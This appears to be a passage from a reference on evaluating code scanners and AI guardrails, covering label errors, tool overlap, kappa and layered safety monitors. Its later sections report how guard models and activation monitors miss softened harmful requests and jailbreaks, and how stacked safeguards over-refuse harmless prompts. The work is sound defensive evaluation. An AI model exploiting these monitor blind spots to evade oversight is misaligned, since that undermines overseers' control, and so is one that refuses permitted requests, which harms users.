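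The precision of these tools depends mostly on how the "insignificant" warnings are counted. With the unknown cases left out, precision is 33% if insignificant warnings count as wrong, 69% if they count as right, and 52% if they count as neither. A buyer who cares only about security flaws would put precision at 8%.

Deciding whether insignificant warnings count as correct can also reverse a ranking. Suppose NIST checks 30 warnings from each of two tools. Tool A has 12 security or quality warnings, 3 insignificant ones and 15 false ones. Tool B has 8, 16 and 6. Tool A has the higher precision, 40% against 27%, if insignificant warnings count as wrong, but Tool B is ahead by 80% to 50% if they count as correct.

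Vendors and analysts can reasonably disagree about which warnings are insignificant. C programs request memory with the function malloc, and a program may crash if it doesn't check whether the request failed. GrammaTech's scanner CodeSonar warned about missing checks by default. In the 2008 volume, Paul Anderson of GrammaTech defends these warnings as true positives but accepts that some users find them unnecessary. Changing one setting removed 167 warnings of one type on the web server Lighttpd. NIST's later rules treat such warnings as insignificant for some programs, on the grounds that a program with no memory left might as well crash.

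NIST also changed how it classified one kind of warning. Some functions contain a flaw that never causes harm because every caller supplies safe values. In 2009, NIST counted a warning about such a function as false, but in 2010 it could count as a quality warning, because a later programmer might call the function with unsafe values. A tool's measured precision could therefore rise between the two exercises even if neither the tool nor the code had changed.

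Acting on a technically correct warning can even do damage. Christey describes a well-known case where a tool reported that the encryption library OpenSSL was reading uninitialised memory. The warning was correct, but the developers had done this deliberately, as an extra source of randomness. After a programmer "fixed" it in Debian, a version of Linux, Debian's copy of OpenSSL could generate only a small number of different encryption keys.

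### Errors in the answer key

The official answers in a test set can also be wrong. A good way to find such errors is to run a tool whose developers claim it never makes a mistake. NIST has a track for these tools, and its rules, the Ockham criteria, disqualify a tool for one incorrect finding. Whenever the tool and the official answers disagree, somebody has to find out which is wrong.

Frama-C, which analyses C programs, was the only tool in this track of the fifth SATE. It passed, and its results revealed three systematic errors in the Juliet test suite, affecting 416 test cases. That is only about 0.7% of the suite's C and C++ cases, but the errors were spread unevenly, so they could matter more for particular types of flaw.

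In the next round, NIST compared the output of Frama-C and a second tool, Astrée, with Juliet 1.3, the successor to the version used before. It found many more mistakes, including several systematic ones in the test programs and thousands in the manifest, the file that lists where the known flaws are. NIST's slides give 19,142 as the number of flawed places it considered, so thousands of errors is a lot. If the manifest omits a real flaw or gives the wrong line, a scanner that reports the flaw correctly may lose a point. People had been using Juliet for years by then, but the results of ordinary scanners, which everyone expects to make mistakes, had not led anyone to correct all these entries.

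EVMbench, a 2026 benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, had similar trouble within two weeks of its release. It tests how well AI agents find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. It contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 security audits. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the collection and disputed four vulnerabilities that EVMbench classed as high severity, saying that the described attacks do not work.

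One of the attacks needs a subtraction to go below zero and wrap round to an enormous number, so that the attacker can drain a deposit. It fails because the contract's version of its programming language aborts the transaction when a subtraction goes below zero. Another attack, which cancels the same order twice to get two refunds, fails because the contract erases the order's owner at the first cancellation and rejects any later attempt.

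OpenZeppelin was developing its own AI security tools, so it had a commercial interest in how such tools are judged, but its arguments are about public code and a programmer can check them. If it is right, a tool that correctly ignored the four disputed vulnerabilities would find at most 116 of the 120 listed, or 97%, while a tool that repeated the auditors' mistakes could reach 100%. This could change the ranking of two tools with close scores, but it hardly matters when the scores are far apart. OpenZeppelin reviewed only a subset, so there may be more errors.

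### One request, two policies

Guardrail tests can have careless labels too, but better checking cannot settle every label, because policies differ on what a guardrail should block. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a steamy love scene between two married characters. Artificial Analysis's policy would allow this, but the policy Google publishes with its guard model ShieldGemma prohibits requests for content that refers to sexual acts or aims to arouse. A guardrail that blocks the request is therefore correct under Google's policy and wrong under Artificial Analysis's.

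Such requests can change a score considerably. The invented guardrail in the first section of this reference caught 80 of 100 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 45 harmless ones, for a precision of 64%. Suppose 40 of those 45 were love scenes, and the test contained no other love scenes. Under a policy that forbids love scenes, the same verdicts would give a precision of 96%, and recall would rise from 80% to 86%.

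Evaluators do not always score a guardrail against the policy they give it. Artificial Analysis supplied its policy to the models that accept one, but took the prompts from three older datasets, whose annotators had their own guidelines. Even if a model applied the supplied policy perfectly, its outputs might not match some of the labels.

*Poly-Guard* avoids this problem by deriving its examples from safety policies, so each "harmful" label refers to a written rule. If a vendor disputes a label, both sides can at least consult the same text. Its developers tested 19 guardrails, and many did well on some categories of risk and badly on others. A low score in a category may mean that the guardrail missed content it was supposed to catch, or that its maker never intended it to enforce that rule. Scanner evaluators use applicable recall to separate these two cases.

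Written policies can also help evaluators check existing labels. *CourtGuard*, a system in which language models argue about whether an item breaks a policy, includes an audit of benchmark labels. Such an audit is much cheaper than asking experts to reread every item, and it should be good at finding items that deserve a second look. But a disagreement with a label does not prove that the label is wrong, because the original annotator may have followed another policy or the models may have misread theirs.

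People who label the same items also often disagree. In a study of safety labels in Bengali, human annotators had a kappa of 0.586 on the basic choice between safe and unsafe. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If two raters each call half of the items unsafe, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.586 means they agree on about 79%.

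This disagreement limits what a score can mean, because a guardrail that copied the first rater perfectly would have a recall of only about 79% when scored against the second. Evaluators can reduce careless errors by asking several people to label each item and discussing the disputed ones. But if the raters disagree because the policy is vague, a majority vote produces a single label without making the policy clearer. Reporting the scores on disputed items separately would be more informative.

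### Are vulnerabilities facts and harms judgements?

There is some merit to the objection that the scanner record is a poor guide here, because a vulnerability is a fact about a program and harm is a matter of judgement. If a security researcher says that an attack works, another can run it to check. The dispute over EVMbench can be settled this way, by testing whether the contract pays the second refund. In the sixth SATE, NIST likewise supplied inputs that triggered almost all of the Wireshark flaws. There is no equivalent test for whether a love scene is harmful.

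But running an attack settles only part of what scanner evaluators had to decide. In the fifth SATE, 67% of the sampled C warnings were rated security, quality or insignificant. All of these warnings were true, but analysts still had to judge how much they mattered. In their rules for 2010, Okun and colleagues tell analysts to consider the program's "intended security policy", noting that displaying a phone number is a serious leak in some programs and normal behaviour in others. An evaluator of guardrails for personal data would have to make the same judgement.

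NIST's analysts were not especially consistent either. When they rechecked those 30 warnings from 2008, they changed two verdicts from true to false and three from false to true, and kept the other 25, or 83%. The sample is tiny, and a team rechecking its own work is different from two people labelling independently, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 79% above. But it is no evidence that labelling code was much easier. The analysts could not settle some warnings at all. Christey spent at least half an hour on one that was false on every operating system except Solaris, and still could not decide whether it was true there.

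Some guardrail verdicts are close to factual. If an email contains hidden instructions to forward a user's files, an evaluator can give the email to an AI agent in a test environment and see whether the agent forwards the files. The result may not hold for other agents, just as a software exploit may work only on certain versions or settings of the program it attacks.

Guardrail benchmarks least resemble scanner benchmarks when operators want opposite things. Almost no developer wants a buffer overflow, so people usually argue only about how much one matters. NIST could settle many of these arguments with a convention, such as letting tools assume the worst about where a program will run. But no convention can label a love scene correctly for every operator, so a guardrail's score is useful only to operators whose policy is close to the one used to write the labels.

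## How often tools find the same flaws or harms

A company gains little from running a second scanner if it finds the same flaws as the first, but catches many more if it finds different ones. Researchers therefore measure overlap, the share of true flaws that more than one tool finds. Since 2004, most have correctly reported that scanners find different flaws, but scanners also tend to miss the same flaws. Early studies could hardly notice this because nobody knew which flaws every tool had missed.

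Guard models also disagree about individual items. Whether they miss the same harmful items is mostly unknown, because the available studies measure how often the models agree, not how much their misses overlap.

### Overlap on real programs, 2004 to 2009

In 2004 Rutar and colleagues had far too many warnings to check, so their Java tools may have differed partly in their false alarms. Visual Studio Magazine's *App-Scanning Security Tools Fall Short* describes a small 2007 experiment by Fortify Software, which sold a code scanner. Five tools, including Fortify's, examined one open-source program for blogging and managing web content. A Fortify researcher verified every reported bug and kept only real security problems, so false alarms could not explain the differences between tools. The tools' findings had almost nothing in common, even when the tools worked in similar ways. All five found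 one vulnerability, a simple case of cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers.

Only one tool found a serious flaw that let attackers write to the server's file system. A fuzzing tool, which sends a program unexpected input, exploited the flaw by accident, overwrote a Windows system file and left the test machine unable to start. Jacob West, who managed Fortify's security research group, said nobody on his team had expected so little overlap, though he was wary of drawing broad conclusions from one program. Fortify was judging its own product, but the result didn't make it look good, since no tool found close to all the bugs.

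NIST's first exposition, in 2008, involved more tools and programs, but its analysts often failed to notice that two warnings concerned the same flaw, so they underestimated the overlap. The tools may also have shared gaps. Okun and colleagues compared the 2008 warnings with security experts' list of the 25 most dangerous programming errors. Together, the tools reported 13 of the 25 types, or 21 counting closely related types. No tool reported anything under the other four, which include missing access control and sending sensitive information unencrypted. This is weak evidence of shared gaps, because the programs may not have contained such flaws and about a quarter of the warnings had no CWE number.

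The second SATE, in 2009, was better designed for measuring overlap. Four or five tools analysed each program. NIST picked 521 of the 19,287 warnings at random, and its analysts looked for other tools' warnings about the same flaws. They identified 105 true flaws that they considered significant.

| Number of tools that found the flaw | Buffer errors | All other flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 41 | 45 |
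| Two | 12 | 31 | 43 |
| Three | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Four | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 22 buffer errors, such as memory overflows, 82% were found by more than one tool, compared with 51% of the other flaws. Okun, Black and Delaitre conclude in *The Second Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2009* that overlap is higher for well-known types of flaw. That seems plausible, because most makers of C scanners will have worked on buffer errors. However, all 22 buffer errors were in a single program, so something about that program could also explain the difference.

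The sampling method probably exaggerated the overlap. NIST sampled individual warnings, so a flaw that three tools reported was about three times as likely to enter the sample as a flaw that one tool reported. If every warning had the same small chance of selection, dividing each count in the table by the number of tools that found those flaws would correct for this. The share of flaws that only one tool found would then rise from 43% to about 62%. NIST's actual procedure was more complicated, so 62% is a rough figure. The analysts also overlooked matches again, which understated the overlap. When they rechecked their work after the workshop, the number of matches between warnings from different tools rose from 151 to 211.

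These counts leave out flaws that every tool missed. For two of the programs, NIST also had security experts search by hand, and they found 13 flaws. At least one of the four tools gave a related warning for seven of these, and two or three tools did for six of the seven. No tool reported anything related to the other six flaws, two of which let ordinary users do things that only an administrator should be able to do. The tools therefore largely agreed about the flaws the experts found, since for 12 of the 13, either at least two tools gave a related warning or none did. Thirteen flaws is a small sample, but unlike the 105, they did not come from the tools.

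### Flaws that every tool missed

NIST could count missed flaws properly in the fifth SATE because it knew where every flaw in the Juliet programs was. Eight tools analysed the 61,387 synthetic cases in C and C++. About 49% of the cases, or some 30,000, were missed by all eight. About 25% were found by exactly one tool and another 25% by two or more, but no case was found by all eight.

These percentages depend a good deal on Juliet's templates. A scanner that recognises one template may find hundreds of almost identical flaws, and a template that no scanner recognises may add hundreds of misses. Some tools' developers also never claimed to cover every type of flaw in the suite. However, NIST found higher overlap on CVEs than on synthetic cases, even though recall on CVEs was mostly lower. This is probably because scanners can find only a few CVEs, and those few are simple enough for several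 scanners to find.

Scanners missed even more in later studies of real vulnerabilities. *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested seven free scanners, including CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube, on 165 CVEs from 165 open-source programs. About 71% of the vulnerabilities escaped all seven. The scoring was fairly generous, since it grouped flaws and scanner rules into ten broad classes and did not require a tool to name the exact type. Li and colleagues also report that the tools had rules for the relevant classes, so a lack of such rules doesn't fully explain the misses.

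Most of these studies compare static tools with each other. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) compares five static tools with 13 fuzzers, which are a form of dynamic testing. Its main test set is Magma, whose makers put 112 known bugs back into newer versions of seven open-source C and C++ programs. They chose the bugs regardless of how people had originally found them. A set of bugs discovered by fuzzers would have given the fuzzers an unfair advantage.

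Even so, all 18 tools missed more than half of the bugs. The fuzzers found very similar sets of bugs, while the static tools found more varied ones, and the two groups found almost none of the same bugs. Differences in scoring may explain a little of this. A fuzzer got credit when hidden markers in the code recorded that it had triggered a bug. A static tool got credit for reporting a similar type of flaw, with up to 27 related CWE types accepted for each bug. But most of the bugs remained undetected even when the researchers also checked the static tools' reports by hand.

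Tools that are built alike seem to find similar bugs. Several of the fuzzers are closely related, including AFL and two versions of its descendant AFL++. The static tools differ more in how they work. Flawfinder searches the text of the code for suspicious patterns, while Clang's analyser simulates paths through the program. If this link between design and findings also holds for guard models, two products that share a base model or training data will catch more of the same harms than one would expect from their different brand names.

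### Comparing overlap with chance

Delaitre, Okun and Fong point out in *Of Massive Static Analysis Data* that a company choosing a set of tools needs to know how effective and how independent they are. Two scanners are independent if one is as likely to find a flaw the other finds as a flaw the other misses. Tool A would then find the same share of the flaws Tool B finds as of all flaws.

In the fifth SATE, Tool A found 17% of all the synthetic C and C++ flaws, so by chance it should have found 17% of those that Tool B found. It found 47%, which means it was almost three times as likely to find a flaw that B had found as one picked at random from the whole suite. The raw overlap alone could make the tools seem quite different, because A still missed more than half of B's findings.

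Two scanners can have little overlap in the flaws they find and still share blind spots. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, 500 of which are too complex for any scanner. Two scanners each find 200 of the 500 simpler flaws, independently of each other. Each finds 40% of the simpler flaws, and so 40% of the other's 200. They therefore share 80 flaws, a quarter of the 320 they find together. But each scanner finds only 20% of all the flaws in the program, so the 80 they share is twice the 40 expected if their findings were independent across the whole program.

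In its report on the sixth SATE, NIST notes that tools found simple bugs more readily than complex ones in every language and program. Almost every tool, for instance, missed the most complex flaws in Wireshark.

Specialisation has the opposite effect. Tool F found 20% of all the synthetic flaws but only 16% of Tool B's findings, slightly less than chance would predict, probably because the two tools targeted partly different types of flaw. The raw overlap between two tools mixes both effects, so an evaluator can't tell from it whether they miss the same things.

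The overall results for the eight tools also rule out independence. Eight independent tools, each with a recall of 8.5%, would all miss a given case with a probability of 0.915⁸, or 49%, the same as in the actual test. Exactly one would find it with a probability of 8 × 0.085 × 0.915⁷, or about 37%, so 72% of the detected cases would be found by only one tool. That share would be even higher if the tools had unequal recall. In the actual test, only half of the detected cases were found by exactly one tool, so the tools' findings overlapped more than those of independent tools would, even though no case was found by all eight.

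### Estimating the number of undetected flaws

Blind spots also undermine a tempting way to estimate how many flaws a program has. Biologists use the method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 fish, and 10 of those have a mark. Since a fifth of the second catch has a mark, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the total, and the lake has about 500 fish. The general formula is

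`N = n₁ × n₂ / m`

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both.

For software, two scanners can provide the two catches. The Juliet programs are a good test of the method because the true number of flaws is known. Tool A found 17% of the 61,387 flaws, or about 10,436. These included 47% of the flaws Tool B found, so the estimated total is 10,436 / 0.47, or about 22,200. (The number of flaws Tool B found cancels out.) The table compares this with the same calculation for Tools F and B.

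| Tools | Share of B's findings expected by chance | Actual share | Estimated number of flaws | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17% | 47% | 22,200 | 61,387 |
| F and B | 20% | 16% | 76,700 | 61,387 |

With A and B, the estimate is almost two thirds too low. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but many were nearly impossible for either tool to find. In the invented example with 1,000 flaws, the formula gives 200 × 200 / 80 = 500, which is the number of simpler flaws. With F and B, the estimate is a quarter too high because the two tools tended to find different kinds of flaws.

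An evaluator who believed the estimate from A and B would put Tool A's recall at 47% when it was really 17%. On production software nobody knows the true number, so the evaluator couldn't notice the mistake or tell which pair of tools gives the better estimate.

Guardrail operators could easily make the same mistake. Running a second guardrail on the same traffic takes much less work than reading random messages to find what the first one missed. But the second guardrail will reveal only the misses it can detect. If both miss harmful requests in an unusual dialect, for example, the operator will conclude that such requests are very rare.

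### Agreement between guard models

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) reports how far guard models agree. The study tested chatbots that consult documents before they answer. Five language models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions: without documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic, and with unrelated articles. Three guard models (Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and Allen AI's WildGuard) then labelled the answers as safe or unsafe.

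Cohen's kappa was 0.66 for one pair of guard models, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. The three models flagged similar shares of the answers overall, so an operator who compared only the totals would have thought them interchangeable, but they were sensitive to different kinds of harm.

To illustrate these kappas, suppose two guard models each flag 30% of the answers. With a kappa of 0.47, they would give different verdicts on about 22% of all answers, and each would flag about 63% of what the other flags. With a kappa of 0.66, they would differ on about 14%, and each would flag about 76% of what the other flags. This is much more agreement than chance would produce, but two such products would still treat many users differently.

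The study also contains a possible sign that guard models miss some of the same harms. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three guard models flagged it. They separately checked whether each answer gave the harmful information the question asked for. Some answers gave that information but did not count as unsafe, so at least two guard models let them pass. These may not all be misses, because the information came from Wikipedia and a reasonable policy might allow a chatbot to repeat some of it.

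Agreement can vary greatly with the kind of conversation. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, had three models judge 200 items in each of several scenarios. The average kappa was 0.89 for requests that mixed languages, 0.83 for jailbreaks, 0.72 when the chatbot had taken on a persona, and only 0.44 when the user pressed the chatbot over several turns to agree. In another scenario all the kappas were exactly 1, but the researchers do not treat this as evidence that the models agreed independently.

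The drop to 0.44 is weaker evidence about guard models than it looks. Only one of the three judges, Llama Guard, is a guard model. The other two are large general-purpose language models. In the conversations with pressure, those two had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, while Llama Guard had 0.24 with one and 0.28 with the other. The low average therefore reflects a split between Llama Guard and the general models. Llama Guard could be handling long conversations badly, or the general models could share an error.

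Unsafe answers were also very rare in that scenario, where the answer key marked two of 200 items as unsafe. Kappa is unstable when unsafe answers are this rare. If two judges each flag two items out of 200, kappa is 1 when they pick the same two, about 0.49 when they have one in common, and slightly below zero when they have none. The judges agree on at least 98% of the items in all three cases.

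### Policy, threshold and skill

Two guard models can disagree because they enforce different policies, use different thresholds, or differ in how well they recognise harm. The cause matters to a buyer because an operator can often change a policy or threshold in the settings, but poor recognition of harm usually calls for more training or another product.

The guardrails in *RAG-Safety-Bench* had different policies. ShieldGemma checked each answer against four policies, which covered dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. LlamaGuard used a longer list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons, and WildGuard's categories include misinformation and privacy. The test questions included financial crime, which ShieldGemma's four policies don't obviously cover. If ShieldGemma passes an explanation of how to launder money and LlamaGuard flags it, both may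 be applying their policies correctly. To separate such cases from other disagreements, an evaluator can recalculate agreement using only the harms that both policies cover, as applicable recall does for scanners.

If two models would rank all the answers in the same order, from most to least harmful, and differ only in their thresholds, the stricter one flags everything the more lenient one flags, plus some more. The same pattern can appear with a single model. If one operator treats Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe and another treats it as safe, they could disagree about more than a third of the harmful items.

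Different thresholds are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, because the guard models flagged similar shares of the answers. If one model flagged 30% and another flagged 25%, and both ranked the answers identically, their kappa would be 0.88, far above the 0.47 and 0.48 in the study. Thresholds may still matter within a category, because a model could be strict about hate speech and lenient about explosives but have an ordinary flag rate overall.

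Skill is what remains after accounting for policy and threshold, and measuring it requires correct labels. One useful measure is AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random unsafe item higher than a random safe one, which does not depend on any threshold. *Latent Safety Probes* compared guard models and found that ShieldGemma had the highest AUROC on harmful requests, at 0.965, while IBM's Granite Guardian had the highest on unsafe answers, at 0.842. Thresholds therefore cannot explain why the leader changed, but policy might, especially since other models had labeled the answers.

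Evaluators of scanners also have to separate what a tool covers from which warnings it is set to show. A scanner's coverage corresponds to a guardrail's policy, and its warning settings correspond to a guardrail's threshold.

### Why kappa and overlap are not comparable

Scanner overlap measures how often two tools find the same true flaws. It ignores false alarms and everything that neither tool flagged. Kappa measures agreement on all items, including harmless ones, whether or not the tools are right, so two guard models that make the same mistakes have a high kappa.

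In an invented test of 1,000 messages, 100 are harmful. Each guard model flags 100 messages, 40 harmful and 60 harmless. For any two models, overlap is the number of harmful messages both found divided by the number at least one found.

| Pair of guard models | Harmful messages that both flag | Harmless messages that both flag | Kappa | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same false alarms, different catches | 10 | 60 | 0.67 | 14% |
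| Same catches, different false alarms | 40 | 0 | 0.33 | 100% |

The pair with the higher kappa has far less overlap. Real guard models will seldom be this extreme, but a kappa of 0.66 does not mean that two models catch mostly the same harmful items.

If Tool B in the fifth SATE had the same recall as Tool A, 17%, the two scanners' kappa on the flawed cases would be 0.36. A kappa of 0.47 for guard models does not mean that they have more in common than these scanners, because the scanner figure covers only real flaws, while the guard model figure also covers safe answers and includes any errors that the models share.

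A fair comparison would require published results for individual items. Each item would need its correct label under a stated policy, the kind of harm, and every guard model's score, threshold and verdict. Anyone could then calculate the models' overlap on harmful items, compare it with chance, and leave out harms that one of the policies does not cover. NIST released the scanners' output and its analysts' verdicts from its early SATEs, so other researchers could make similar calculations for scanners.

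Readers could also use the file to count the harmful items that every guard model misses, provided the labels come from another source, such as human annotators or documented incidents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* used a majority vote of the guard models to label answers. That is a reasonable way to compare chatbots, but it cannot identify a harm that all the guard models miss, because an answer that none of them flags is labeled safe.

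## Running several tools together

An operator who runs two guardrails has to decide what happens when only one of them flags a message. Under the "any" rule, the system blocks a message if at least one guardrail flags it. Under the "all" rule, it blocks only what every guardrail flags. The "any" rule blocks more harmful messages than the "all" rule, but also more harmless ones.

Adding a well-chosen second scanner has often helped a lot, though it also produced more warnings. The few measurements of combined guard models are less encouraging. In the most direct one, adding a second guard model achieved little more than lowering the first one's threshold would have.

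### Formulas for the two rules

Suppose two guardrails make their mistakes independently. Their recalls are r₁ and r₂, and their false positive rates are f₁ and f₂. The "any" rule misses a harmful message only if both guardrails miss it, so

`recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)` and `false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)`

The "all" rule needs both guardrails to flag the message, so

`recall = r₁ × r₂` and `false positive rate = f₁ × f₂`

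The table shows the results of applying the rules to guardrails that each have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 4%. It also includes a majority vote among three guardrails.

| Set-up | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One guardrail | 80% | 4% |
| Two, "any" rule | 96% | 7.8% |
| Two, "all" rule | 64% | 0.16% |
| Three, majority vote | 90% | 0.5% |

Real tools are seldom independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that fail on the same input. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of harmful messages that each one misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

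`share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))`

If misses are independent, ρ is 0 and 4% of the harmful messages get past both guardrails in the table. With a ρ of 0.5, 12% get past both, so the "any" rule has a recall of 88% instead of 96%. If the guardrails' false alarms are equally correlated, the rule's false positive rate also falls, from 7.8% to 5.9%.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that the false positive rate under the "any" rule lies between the larger of the two rates and their sum, whatever the correlation. Here the range is 4% to 8%. An operator therefore knows the highest possible false positive rate in advance, but the second guardrail might not improve recall.

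### Choosing a second scanner

In the fifth SATE, the benefit of adding a second tool depends heavily on which tool is added. Tool B found 18% of the synthetic C and C++ flaws. Adding Tool E would raise this only to about 21%, because B already finds 68% of what E finds. Adding Tool F would raise it to about 35%. Tool F finds more flaws than Tool E, but most of the difference comes from its lower overlap with B. If B had also found 68% of F's flaws, the two together would have reached only about 24%.

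Combinations help with real vulnerabilities too, at a price. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, ran five free scanners and a commercial one on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. Under the most lenient scoring, a scanner got credit for flagging any affected function for any reason. The commercial scanner was the best single tool and missed 47% of the vulnerabilities, while the best combination missed 30%. Under the strictest scoring, which required the right class of flaw in every affected function, the figures were 80% and 69%. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 21 to 34 percentage points, but these are the numbers of extra vulnerabilities. The gain in points is 11 to 17.)

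The best combinations flagged roughly 8,300 more of the 55,203 functions than the commercial scanner did, an increase of about 15 percentage points. That means reviewing between 240 and 390 more functions for each additional vulnerability found. Not all of the extra flags are false alarms, but few development teams would accept that much extra work.

Three of the free scanners, Infer, Cppcheck and CodeChecker, found the fewest vulnerabilities on their own, yet most of the best combinations include them. Lipp and colleagues picked the smallest combination that reached the highest count, so each scanner in it must have found at least one vulnerability that the others missed. One extra vulnerability is enough for a scanner to be included, but it may not justify the scanner's extra warnings.

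### Every combination of five scanners

In *Finding SQL Injection and Cross Site Scripting Vulnerabilities*, Algaith, Nunes and colleagues (2018) tested all 26 combinations of five free scanners on 132 WordPress plugins. They report sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of sound lines of code that a tool does not flag). The table shows some of the results for SQL injection and cross-site scripting (XSS).

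| Scanners | Rule | Sensitivity, SQL injection | Specificity, SQL injection | Sensitivity, XSS | Specificity, XSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phpSAFE | – | 58.6% | 99.1% | 47.3% | 98.9% |
| RIPS | – | 28.1% | 98.1% | 66.2% | 97.7% |
| WAP | – | 24.0% | 100% | 8.9% | 99.9% |
| phpSAFE, RIPS | Any | 78.2% | 97.6% | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| phpSAFE, WAP | Any | 77.0% | 99.1% | 52.2% | 98.9% |
| RIPS, Pixy | Any | 28.9% | 98.1% | 68.3% | 97.6% |
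| All five | Any | 91.3% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| All five | Majority | 9.4% | 99.8% | 15.4% | 99.8% |
| All five | All | 0% | 100% | 0.3% | 100% |

For SQL injection, phpSAFE is the best single scanner and RIPS is second, but WAP is probably the better one to pair with phpSAFE. RIPS would find about eight more flaws than WAP but add about 95 false alarms, while WAP adds none. For XSS, RIPS is clearly the better addition, because it roughly doubles phpSAFE's recall and WAP hardly improves it.

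Running Pixy alongside RIPS finds only five more SQL injection flaws than running RIPS alone, because RIPS already finds 59 of the 64 that Pixy finds. Neither scanner is designed for object-oriented code, which accounts for 79% of the SQL injection flaws in the test, and this shared limitation makes them a poor combination.

Majority voting did badly because most of these scanners miss most flaws. Three independent tools with 25% recall each would reach only 16% by majority vote. Groups of three averaged 11% on SQL injection, less than the average single scanner.

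The "any" combinations have high recall partly because of how the researchers built the answer list. It combines publicly reported vulnerabilities with flaws that the scanners found and people confirmed. A flaw that all five scanners missed is on the list only if somebody had already reported it.

This also makes the scanners look more complementary than they may be. phpSAFE and WAP both found the same 36 SQL injection flaws, while independent tools with the same recall would have shared about 91. But if the plugins contained another 1,000 such flaws that nobody had found, 36 would be about what chance predicts, and the pair's true recall would be around 30% instead of 77%. The comparison between companions is more reliable than the absolute figures, because undiscovered flaws would lower every combination's recall in the same proportion.

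### What a second guardrail adds

Security researchers widely recommend using several safeguards at once. But in August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote that nobody had measured whether any two safeguards for language models fail on different inputs. Only a few such measurements exist so far.

The most direct evidence comes from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), which tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors. Four were guard models that read the user's request. The other three read the activations, or internal calculations, of Google's Gemma 4, the language model being protected. Karne worded 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, without changing what they asked for. Gemma refused 344 of them when the wording was blunt but answered when it was softer. Monitors matter most for the softer versions of these 344 requests, because the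 model does not stop them itself.

Each monitor's threshold was the one at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages. The best single monitor was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Set-up | False positive rate | Requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, "any" rule | 1.8% | 108 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard with a looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, average of both scores | 1% | 133 |
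| All seven monitors | 1% | 184 |

Adding the second monitor cuts the misses from 153 to 108 but nearly doubles the false alarms. At that higher false alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would miss 116 requests, so the second monitor prevents only eight more misses. When Karne held the false positive rate at 1%, no pair under the "any" rule beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and averaging the scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs. All seven monitors together did worse than the best single monitor, probably because each had to use a stricter threshold to keep the combined rate at 1%.

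Fifteen of the 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. If the two best monitors had missed requests independently, they would have shared about 79 misses, but every pair shared at least 108.

Anthropic reports a better result with a different design, which combines a separate guard model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The combination was more robust than either part alone. Combining two separate guard models helped only modestly, and their scores were more closely correlated than those of the probe and the guard model.

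In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and the combined classifier examines only what the probe flags. This is a form of the "all" rule, so the probe can raise many false alarms as long as it misses very little. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier version. It needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that checks everything.

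These savings also come from better training and engineering, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The system covers a narrow field, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it checks the model's answer as well as the request. Karne's monitors had to detect many kinds of harm from the request alone, which may be why activation probes helped so little there.

### False blocks and delay

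Combined safeguards can block more harmless prompts than their separate results suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When they ran the safeguards one at a time, the system refused 60 of the prompts with at least one of them. With all seven running together, it refused 83, including 23 that it had answered with each safeguard on its own.

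The extra refusals arose because one safeguard adds instructions for the chatbot and another changes characters in the prompt, so each can alter what the chatbot and the other safeguards receive. The formulas above hold only for filters that don't change the message. An ordinary service should have a refusal rate far below 83%, because these prompts were unusually difficult and the chatbot was a small, old model. But an operator should measure false blocks with all the safeguards running together.

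The delay depends on the rule for combining the guardrails' verdicts. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, a moderation service took about 0.26 seconds per message and GPT-4o, used as a guardrail, took about 0.97. Under the "any" rule, a harmless message waits for both verdicts, which takes about 0.97 seconds if the guardrails run at the same time and 1.23 if one runs after the other. Under the "all" rule, the slower guardrail needs to check only what the faster one flags. If the faster one flags 4% of harmless messages, the average delay for harmless messages is about 0.30 seconds.

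### Why guard models may miss the same harms

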